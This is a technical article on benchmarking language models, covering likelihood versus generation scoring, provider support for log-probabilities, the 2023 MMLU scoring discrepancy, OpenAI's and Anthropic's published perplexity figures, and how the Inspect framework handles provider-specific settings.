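The framework adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in the echoed prompt and ignores the one new token that the model generates. NVIDIA lists HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge among the tests that need an endpoint returning these log-probabilities. All four have appeared in many published comparisons of models.

A chat endpoint usually has no equivalent of `echo`, so the harness stops if a task needs log-likelihoods from one and prints: "Loglikelihood is not supported for chat completions. Consider using the completions API instead."

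That advice is useful only if a completions endpoint exists. In *Loglikelihood is not supported*, arulp18 reported the error on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is acceptable English. The user changed the test's type to `generate_until`, which stopped the error but produced scores of 0.0. The model in the user's script, a version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its replies probably never matched a bare "yes" or "no". Its weights are public, and a server such as vLLM would have offered a completions endpoint for it. According to the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, a tester can also apply the model's chat template to the text sent to a completions endpoint, and so score a chat-tuned model by likelihood in its chat format.

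An error message is better than a wrong score, which a proposed change to Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation framework, could produce. The change, still open in May 2026, would let Lighteval run likelihood tests through LiteLLM, a program that connects to many providers. According to the new documentation, models available only through chat, such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, would get a log-probability of minus infinity for every option. All the options would then tie, and the final score would be at chance level, or about 25% on a test with four options. The software would print a warning before the run, but someone using a script to test twenty models overnight could easily miss it and might conclude from the final table that Claude knew nothing about the subject.

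One passage in the same documentation lists Ollama among the servers that support likelihood tests, but another describes it as supporting only generation. A tester can check a server before a long run by sending one request like the one above and looking for log-probabilities next to the words of the prompt.

### Which providers return log-probabilities

OpenAI once offered the kind of endpoint that the harness needs. In 2023, it announced in *gpt 4 api general availability* that it would label its completions interface "legacy" and had no plans to release new public models on it. It replaced the older models there with babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose reported shutdown date was September 28, 2026. These three are not in the list of upcoming shutdowns that OpenAI published in November, which is consistent with their already being gone. The examples in the harness's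 introduction and in Lighteval's proposed documentation still use two of them, so copying either command will probably produce an error.

Some of OpenAI's chat models return log-probabilities for the tokens they write and for a few likely alternatives at each position. This allows a limited form of likelihood scoring if every possible answer is a single token. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a test that compared the probabilities GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave to "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. Under one version of the prompt, five of GPT-4o mini's results were unusable because "yes" or "no" was not among the alternatives returned. The other closed models the researchers tried rejected the request or returned no usable values.

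Both of those GPT-4o models will shut down on January 14, 2027, according to OpenAI, and only some of the newer ones return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its chat interface, says that the available settings can depend on the model, especially for reasoning models. The reasoning model o3-mini returned no log-probabilities in *RubricRefine* (2026). In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4 but could not get the same request to work with GPT-5.4 mini. The request to GPT-5.4 mini had reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the model would settle on an answer before producing the first token of its final answer, so that token's probability would reveal little about how the model had weighed the options.

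Anthropic does not return log-probabilities. *DECK* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, used log-probabilities from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but could use Claude Sonnet 4.6 only as a judge model. Google's support depends on the interface. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities through Google's own API. In the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, however, Jiri_Podivin found that Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint rejected the log-probability field as unknown for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply confirmed that Google did not support it there yet. That was an older model, and Google may have added the field since.

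| Service | Log-probabilities for tokens the model writes | Log-probabilities for text the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chat | Some models | No |
| OpenAI, completions | Yes, on models now retired | Yes, on models now retired |
| Anthropic | No | No |
| Google Gemini | Yes for 2.5 Flash, through Google's own API | No |
| Weights & Biases | Yes | Yes |
| IBM watsonx.ai | Yes | Yes, according to EleutherAI |
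| The tester's own vLLM or llama.cpp server | Yes | Yes |

The same problem can arise with open-weight models. Hugging Face's Inference Providers passes requests to companies that host such models, but it offers only a chat endpoint, so Lighteval cannot run likelihood tests through it. The tester has to find a different host or run the model locally.

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini offer no current models that the harness can score by likelihood (see the right-hand column). An outsider who wants to include any of these models in a comparison has to score generated text instead.

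### Generation versions of the same tests

A tester can turn a likelihood test into a generation test by listing the options in the prompt, having the model write a letter, and having the framework compare it with the correct one. In the preview of version 0.5, described in a newer edition of EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, a tester can choose the format by adding it to the test's name. `arc_easy@cloze` scores the full text of each answer on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The other built-in formats are `mcqa` for lettered options, `generate` for a written answer and `cot` for a written answer with reasoning. Putting the format in the name is an improvement, since two people who both report "ARC-Easy" may have run rather different tests.

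Berriche and colleagues scored eight open-weight models on RedSage-Bench by both likelihood and generation, this time without the faulty stop sequence. For half of the models, the two scores were within two percentage points of each other. But Gemma-4 fell from first by likelihood (86.6%) to second to last by generation (45.7%), while Qwen3.6 rose from second to last (59.2%) to a tie for first (85.9%).

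No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. On 100 security questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen3.6 scored 80% by likelihood and 57% by the other method. A 23-point gap is hard to attribute to chance even on so few questions, though a gap of a few points would mean little. Berriche and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of this experiment because the interfaces they used did not return log-probabilities, so nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can say how much those models' scores would have changed.

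Likelihood scoring measures which of the given answers a model assigns the highest probability, even if it would never have written any of them. Generation also tests whether the model can produce an answer in a form the grader recognises. This formatting requirement probably explains part of Gemma-4's low score. In another test in the same audit, the prompt gave the reply format as "ANSWER: X", and Gemma-4 often copied the X instead of replacing it with the letter of its answer.

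Provider limits are another source of error. One test in the audit, SecEval, allowed only five tokens for an answer, which is enough for a letter. Berriche and colleagues reached GPT-5.4 through an Azure endpoint that rejected any limit below 16, so it returned an error for all 2,189 questions. The grader then searched the error messages for letters, found a few that happened to be correct, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. A framework that stops at the first error, or at least counts errors separately, would have made the problem obvious.

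Likelihood scoring avoids most of these failures. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a set of advanced mathematics questions, recommends it because there is no answer to extract from a longer text and no random sampling. The results seem highly repeatable. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), every model made the same choices on at least 99.5% of the items in two tests when the cloze-format runs were repeated. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also argues that comparing likelihoods reduces the influence of option order. That is true in the cloze format, where the model never sees the other options. But with lettered options, the model still reads them in some order, and a preference for the letter A would affect its probabilities as well as its writing.

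The better method depends on the model and the purpose. Biderman and colleagues favour likelihood for base models and for small or weak ones, which may have learned an answer but fail to write it properly. They consider generation closer to how people use chat models. That seems decisive for a company choosing a model for customer support, because its customers will see only what the model writes. A researcher comparing two training datasets on small models would learn more from likelihood, since the probability of the right answer can rise well before that answer becomes the model's top choice.

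According to *Auditing the Audit* (2026), likelihood is the intended scoring method for BBQ, a test of social bias, and for one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A version of either test that scores generated text may well be a good test, but its scores should not be compared directly with the published ones.

### One test, three scores: MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in its developers' paper. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects. Hugging Face found at least three programs for running the test in use: the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, and the versions in Stanford's HELM framework and EleutherAI's harness.

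As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains, all three used the same questions and put the same five solved examples before each one. The prompts differed slightly. The harness, for instance, left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The larger difference was in how each program decided what the model had answered:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
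- HELM took the most probable token out of the model's whole vocabulary, so the model lost the mark if that token was not the right letter.
- The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
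| LLaMA 13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 percentage points lower under the harness than under the other two, and fell behind Falcon 40B, which it had clearly beaten under both. The weakest models scored higher under the harness. GPT-NeoX 20B was close to the 25% expected from guessing when it had to choose a letter, but reached 33% when the harness scored the full text of the answers.

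HELM uses a form of generation and the original code uses a form of likelihood scoring, yet their results differ by at most 0.024. The large gap is between two ways of scoring by likelihood. So a label such as "likelihood" or "generation" is not enough to compare two scores. The close match between HELM and the original code may depend on the models, which were nearly all base models that had just seen five examples of the required format. Modern chat models often receive no examples, and Berriche and colleagues' results show how much the two methods' results can differ for them.

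Contributors to the harness rewrote its version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. That fixed the ranking, but "MMLU, run with the harness" could now refer to either of two tests, depending on the software version.

To include closed models, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) scored every model on the answer letter it wrote, a method that works through a chat endpoint. To treat all providers alike, it used the same five examples per subject and the same prompts for every model, except that Claude needed different prompts.

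### What Biderman and colleagues recommended

A year after the MMLU episode, Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, published lessons from three years of maintaining it. They ran five base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, in the cloze and lettered formats, without solved examples. Mistral 7B rose from 50.1% in the cloze format to 72.4% with letters, while Falcon 7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. The gap between the two models was therefore 9.9 points in the cloze format and 46.5 with letters.

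EleutherAI's own model, GPT-NeoX 20B, scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze format and 26.5% with letters. Biderman and colleagues write that if letters had been the standard when EleutherAI developed the model, the group might have judged its training data worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

They mainly recommend that anyone who publishes a score also release the exact code behind it. Anyone who can't should at least publish the full prompts, the method used to normalise probabilities or extract answers, and the amount of work put into adjusting the prompts for each model. The last item is easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal when a company compares its own model with a competitor's. They also recommend reporting uncertainty, using tests that resemble real use, and reading a sample of the model's answers before trusting the average score.

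The harness prints a standard error next to each score by default, which estimates how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. The `--log_samples` option saves every answer. For closed chat models, EleutherAI advises running ten questions first and checking that the grader reads the answers correctly, which would have caught the GPT-5.4 error at once.

A more debatable policy of the project is that, when several versions of a test exist, the harness gives priority to whatever the people who train large models agree on, ahead of the test's official code. Biderman and colleagues argue that developers are hard to persuade to change their methods and that outsiders often cannot rerun the developers' models, so the only way to get a comparable number is to copy what the developers did. But this gives companies some influence over how others test their products, and Biderman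 and colleagues complain in the same paper that the field has let developers "grade their own homework". The policy is probably still the best choice for a tool whose users mainly want to compare their results with published ones, but it is less suitable for a regulator or a customer who wants an independent opinion.

The problems they described persisted two years later. Berriche and colleagues built a framework that applied the same prompt layout, generation settings and answer extraction to all eight cybersecurity tests wherever the tests allowed it. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one test. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the problems extend beyond the small base models that Biderman and colleagues used. Berriche and colleagues offer the framework as a way to find out which choices a score depends on, and do not present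 their settings as the correct ones. Several of those choices, such as how to treat an answer that the grader cannot read, have more than one reasonable setting.

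## Perplexity: why OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures cannot be compared

A framework can also use token probabilities without asking the model any questions, by calculating the model's perplexity on ordinary text, such as a news article or a file of code. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. AI companies track perplexity while training their models but have rarely published it.

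On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave results for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity as "a metric to compare between model developers". Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two sets of figures are on different scales, so they don't show which company's models predict text better.

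### What each company published

Both companies scored their models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, teach it to reason, use tools and answer helpfully.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. OpenAI kept this code out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic used code from its own codebase.

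The table gives some of the results as losses, which for OpenAI means the natural logarithm of perplexity. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both releases. Each column runs from older to newer models, and models in the same row are not meant to be equivalent.

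| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic model | Loss on Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 |

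These figures are almost certainly not on the same scale. If they were, Claude 1, from March 2023, would predict code far better than the strongest model OpenAI had in November 2026.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next token. If that probability is 0.2, the token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, or about 1.61. The unit is the nat. The tester does the same for every token in the text and averages the results. For a text of *n* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ:

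$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers because it is based on an average per token. A long token is usually harder to predict than a short one because it contains more text. A model with long tokens therefore tends to have a higher perplexity, even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well.

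Bits per byte avoids this problem. The tester adds up the loss over the whole text, converts it from nats to bits by dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693), and divides by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{n \times \text{loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes. Model A's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, and model B's into 200.

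| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 1.6 nats | 1.9 nats |
| Perplexity | 4.95 | 6.69 |
| Loss over the whole text | 400 nats | 380 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.577 | 0.548 |

Although model A has the better perplexity, model B has the better bits per byte and is the better predictor of this text, because it gave the whole text a higher probability. A compression program can give likely text a short code and unlikely text a long one, so it could shrink the 1,000 bytes to about 69 with B's predictions and about 72 with A's. This is why Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

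Such reversals also happen with real models. Taylor and McCoy ran 18 open-weight models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral 8x7B had a better (lower) perplexity than Gemma 3 27B, 4.10 compared with 4.74, but its tokenizer had cut the text into 328,704 tokens and Gemma's into 294,912. After a correction for this difference, Mixtral scored 4.99 and Gemma 4.90. The corrected gap is small enough that I would call the two models about equal on this text.

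### Why converting the units would not be enough

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss in different units and on different code. The difference in units alone could explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 and Claude Fable 5.2's 0.237. If OpenAI's figures are per token, its tokens average four bytes of code, and Anthropic's figures are per byte, then GPT-4o's loss would be 0.226 per byte. That is slightly better than the loss of Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model released more than two years later, so the ranking would be implausible with or without this conversion.

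Even with the right conversion, the figures would still come from different test code. Long configuration files in which most lines look alike are easier to predict than experimental code full of unusual names and numbers. If Anthropic's sample has more of the easier code, all its models will have lower losses than they would on OpenAI's sample. Only someone with access to both samples could measure the effect.

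Faisal reports that Kaplan considers only the shapes of the two curves comparable, while oaoage's Japanese report *Anthropic の研究* (2026) says he allows comparisons of their slopes. I think "shapes" is safer, because a slope also depends on the unit. A drop of 0.1 per token would be only 0.025 per byte if tokens averaged four bytes.

Comparing percentage changes in loss removes the difference in units, but the results still depend on the text each company used. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 16% below GPT-4's, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 24% below Claude 1's. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out in March 2023, but these figures don't establish that Anthropic has improved faster since then. No model can predict every name or number in a codebase, and if OpenAI's sample contains more of this unpredictable material, the same improvement would produce a smaller percentage drop. Claude 1 was also a weaker model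 than GPT-4, which left Anthropic more room for improvement.

The timing of changes is easier to compare. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve also became much steeper in 2026. So pretraining seems to have sped up at both companies around the same time.

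Even the figures on OpenAI's own curve may not be comparable with each other. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it probably splits text into fewer, longer tokens. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look slightly worse than it was, so the improvement from 0.91 to 0.904 would be an underestimate.

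### What open tools can do with the weights

Anyone with the weights of two models can run both on the same text and remove the effect of the tokenizer. Taylor and McCoy's correction, which they call the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, needs only each model's perplexity and its number of tokens. It spreads the model's total loss over the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer would have produced:

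$$\text{normalised perplexity} = \text{perplexity}^{\,n_{\text{model}}/n_{\text{Llama 3}}}$$

For Mixtral 8x7B, the exponent is 328,704 divided by 288,768, or about 1.138, and 4.104 to that power is 4.99. On any one text, this method ranks models in the same order as bits per byte, since both depend only on the total loss. It is convenient because testers can apply it to results from an ordinary program such as llama.cpp. However, Taylor and McCoy used only one text, and it is public, so some of the models may have been trained on it.

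Marin, a project that trains its own open models, documents a more detailed tool in *Perplexity Gap Analysis*. Each model reads the same documents with its own tokenizer, and the tool assigns the loss on each token to the bytes the token covers. This gives bits per byte for the whole text and shows which documents one model predicts worse than another. The example in the documentation compares Marin's 32-billion-parameter model with a Qwen model of the same size. By default, the tool reads at most 256 documents per dataset and 32 kilobytes of each.

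Marin warns that code and web pages may have been in a model's training data, and recommends checking where a surprising result came from before treating it as a sign of ability. Base models are also sensitive to labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", so a text laid out as a chat may favour a model that saw more chats in pretraining.

Paloma, a benchmark by Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), measures how well a model predicts 546 kinds of English text and code, including posts from 100 Reddit communities and files in many programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues object to the common practice of measuring perplexity on one body of text and assuming that the result holds for others. The same objection applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, because each company measured only on its own code.

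Some evidence suggests that the kind of text matters less than one might fear. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured tokenizer-independent perplexity for the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, using text published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The results on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix were strongly correlated, although individual datasets sometimes agreed less well. A test on code might therefore rank two companies' models much as a broader test would, provided both companies used the same code.

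### Why outsiders cannot run the test on GPT or Claude

All these tools need the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies, and chat endpoints do not return it. Outsiders could once get these probabilities from OpenAI. EleutherAI's *lm_perplexity*, which scores models on a large collection of text called the Pile, came with instructions for running GPT-2 on the user's own hardware and for scoring GPT-3 with only an OpenAI API key.

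Restoring this feature for today's models would solve only part of the problem. The companies published the losses of base models, but customers get models that have had further training. That training teaches a model to write good answers instead of continuing whatever it reads, which changes the probabilities it gives to ordinary text, often for the worse. Measuring the perplexity of the finished Claude Fable 5.2 would therefore not let an outsider check Anthropic's figure of 0.237.

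According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. If that access included the base models, an evaluator working at both companies could compare their models by running them on the same unpublished text and reporting bits per byte, without either company sharing its weights or code with the other.

### Pachocki's case for the measure

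Pachocki argues that most of modern AI's seemingly separate techniques for different skills draw on intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, progress in prediction should explain much of the progress in other skills.

OpenAI's record gives this some support. According to overfeed.news, he observed that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Perplexity also has practical advantages over ordinary tests. It gives a single number, does not reach a maximum score as quickly, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

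Still, thresholds like these apply only to OpenAI's scale. Anthropic could not adopt a limit of 0.70 unchanged, because its first model already scored 0.313. The two companies would need a common test, or each would need to work out its own equivalent limit.

### Kaplan's objection

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it leaves out everything the model gains afterwards. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number:

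| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. All three models are OpenAI's, so a shared test text would not have prevented this mismatch between loss and score.

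Ivanov's results suggest that roughly half of the progress in open-weight models (with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) does not show up in perplexity. Among the 19 open-weight models, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of closed models.

Loss can also change for reasons that have little to do with ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. 机器之心 lists more realistic causes from Kaplan's post, such as how quickly the developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) near the end of pretraining. Kaplan worries that companies facing a limit on loss would use such choices to make their figures look worse, with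 little harm to the finished product. But two companies could also make different choices without trying to influence the result, and their losses would then differ even on the same text.

The exchange is part of a wider debate about how to pace AI development, in which Kaplan argues that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning.

I find Kaplan's objection decisive for a customer choosing between finished products, because the customer will use the model after all its training is complete. A researcher who wants to know which company is better at pretraining would still learn more from loss, if both companies measured it on the same text.

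Scores on the capability index are also hard to compare. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Claude's three-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model.

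## Inspect: one interface to many providers

A comparison that includes GPT or Claude usually has to score what the models write or do, and Inspect can do this for models from many providers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect.

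### Choosing the model at run time

An Inspect test is called a task and has three parts. The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers. The solver produces an answer to each question, either by sending it to the model once or by running an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the result. This is a complete task with one question:

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
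from inspect_ai.solver import generate
from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample

@task
def capitals():
    question = "Which city is the capital of Australia?"
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(input=question, target="Canberra")],
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=includes(),
    )
```

The file does not name a model. The tester chooses one when starting the run, here a closed model from OpenAI and then a model stored on the tester's own computer:

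```bash
inspect eval capitals.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval capitals.py --model hf/local -M model_path=./my-model
```

Both models get the same question, and the same scorer checks each reply for "Canberra". For the local model, Inspect applies the tokenizer's chat template, if it has one, and samples at random unless the tester adds `-M do_sample=false`. For a base model, the tester can turn the template off.

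Many tests have answers too varied to score with a simple text search, so they need a judge model. Unless the tester names one, Inspect uses the model under test as the judge, so in a comparison of GPT and Claude, each would grade its own answers. The tester can give both models the same judge by adding `--model-role grader=` followed by a model's name.

### Which models Inspect can reach

UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists more than 20 built-in adapters:

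| Route | Built-in support |
|---|---|
| Developers' own APIs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Grok, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Meta, Perplexity |
| Cloud services | AWS Bedrock, AWS SageMaker, Azure AI |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Groq, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Cloudflare, Hugging Face Inference Providers, SambaNova |
| Programs on the tester's machine | Hugging Face transformers, vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, llama-cpp-python, TransformerLens, nnterp |
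| Anything else | OpenAI-compatible endpoints, OpenRouter, LiteLLM proxies, adapters written by the tester |

Inspect can also send raw text to a completions endpoint, and it has a scorer for perplexity. The scorer needs log-probabilities for the prompt, which Inspect gets only from vLLM, running either on the tester's own server or through Amazon SageMaker. Using Inspect therefore doesn't make it possible to run the LM Evaluation Harness's likelihood tests on GPT or Claude.

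The name in the results does not always identify the model that answered. DeepSeek retired the name deepseek-v4-flash on September 10, 2026, but still accepts it and answers with the newer V4.1 Flash. A tester who repeated an August run in October with the same command would have tested a different model. The operator of a LiteLLM proxy can give a model any name, so the log of a run through a proxy may need a note identifying the actual model.

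### Settings that only some providers accept

Inspect gives each setting one name for all providers, but most settings work with only some providers. The table combines UK AISI's *inspect_ai.solver*, a reference page that lists providers for each setting, with more recent notes elsewhere in the documentation. The seed fixes the model's random choices so that a rerun can repeat them. Top-k limits each choice to the *k* most probable tokens, and a frequency penalty makes a token less likely the more often the model has already used it.

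| Setting | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Grok | Mistral | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top-k | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Logit bias | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Frequency penalty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Log-probabilities of written tokens | Some models | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Log-probabilities of supplied text | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
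| Reasoning effort | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most models | On or off | Depends on the model |

"No" means that Inspect does not list the setting for that provider, even if the provider's own software has it. "Yes" does not mean that the setting works with every model the provider offers. Reasoning effort is the only setting in the table that works to some extent with all six providers, and the only one that works with Anthropic's models.

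The official lists of which providers support each setting differ in places. UK AISI's *Options* includes vLLM for top-k and omits Google for log-probabilities, while the reference page omits vLLM and includes Google. Both still include Anthropic for top-k, although Anthropic's interface has rejected that setting since its version of October 21, 2026. A tester who depends on a setting should try it on a few questions first.

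### What happens to an unsupported setting

OpenAI's own interface returns an error when a request includes a setting that the model does not support. In *Model-specific API parameter errors*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that switching models made requests crash, and suggested that OpenAI ignore such settings and add a warning.

UK AISI's *Using Models* explains that many current models reject temperature and top-p, another control on randomness, and that Inspect drops these settings with a warning. Inspect does this for all Anthropic models and for OpenAI's reasoning models while reasoning is on. It also warns when it drops log-probabilities, stop sequences or logit bias for Meta's Muse Spark. By default, warnings appear on the screen and in the log.

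Inspect may not always tell the user when it leaves out a setting. It does not send temperature to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which uses fixed sampling, and the documentation mentions no warning. Other settings stop the request with an error, such as a limit on reasoning tokens for Claude 4.7 and later, where Anthropic has removed that control.

If a tester set the temperature to 0 for GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3 and a Llama model on a local vLLM server, only Llama would run at that temperature. The other three would use their providers' sampling settings, and their scores might vary more from run to run. Someone who saw only the final scores couldn't know this.

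Turning reasoning off would let the temperature setting reach GPT-6 Luna, but on hard questions the loss of reasoning would probably change the score far more than the temperature does. Accepting the random variation and running each question several times is usually better.

### One reasoning setting, many meanings

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Inspect accepts seven levels, from "none" to "max", and converts each to the closest option the provider offers. The next table, based mainly on UK AISI's *Reasoning*, shows what several models do when the tester omits the setting or chooses one of three levels.

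| Model | Not set | "none" | "medium" | "max" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium | Off | Medium | Max |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | Error | Medium | Max |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High | Stays on | Medium | Max |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Medium | Off | Medium | High |
| Grok 4.7 | High | Stays on | Medium | Extra high |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | Off | High | Max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Off | Off | High | High |
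| Kimi K3 | Max | Max | Max | Max |

If a tester leaves out the reasoning effort setting, Kimi K3 runs at its maximum effort while Mistral Medium 3.5 does not reason at all. Choosing "medium" for every model reduces the difference, but three of the eight would still run at a higher level. Choosing "none" is worse, because three models would keep reasoning and GPT-6 Astra would return an error.

Models from different providers may do different amounts of reasoning at the same reasoning level, such as "medium". For some older models, Inspect converts the level into a number of tokens, and "medium" becomes 10,000 for both Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models set the amount themselves, and GPT-5.6 may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt it treats as easy, even at a high level.

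The number of reasoning tokens used is therefore a better basis for comparison than the name of the effort level, although tokenizers differ. Inspect records this number when the provider returns it. The `--model-spec` option lets a tester set an effort level for each model, or run one model at two levels to see how much the setting matters. However, an effort level given separately on the command line overrides these individual settings.

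### Chat Completions and Responses

OpenAI offers two interfaces for its current models. Most OpenAI-compatible endpoints copy the format of the older one, Chat Completions. The newer one, Responses, can carry a model's reasoning from one step of a task to the next. According to OpenAI, it also lets a program continue from an earlier response by giving that response's ID.

By default, Inspect uses OpenAI's Chat Completions API for GPT-4 models and its Responses API for the o-series reasoning models and for GPT-5 and later. A tester can switch to Chat Completions with `-M responses_api=false`, except for models such as GPT-5.5 Pro that work only with Responses.

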